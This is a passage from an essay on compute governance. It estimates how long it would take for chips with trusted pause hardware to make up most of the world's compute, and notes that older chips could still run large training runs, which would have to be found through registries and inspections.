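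Old chips become a smaller share of the total over time. If the world's stock of compute doubled each year and every new chip had the trusted hardware, 90% of compute would have it after 3.3 years and 99% after 6.6. That would be enough for Buterin's purpose, which depends on the share of compute that can be stopped, but the old chips could still carry out about 550 simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP for as long as they lasted. To catch every dangerous run, officials would have to find those chips through registries, inspections and people willing to talk, much as they would now.
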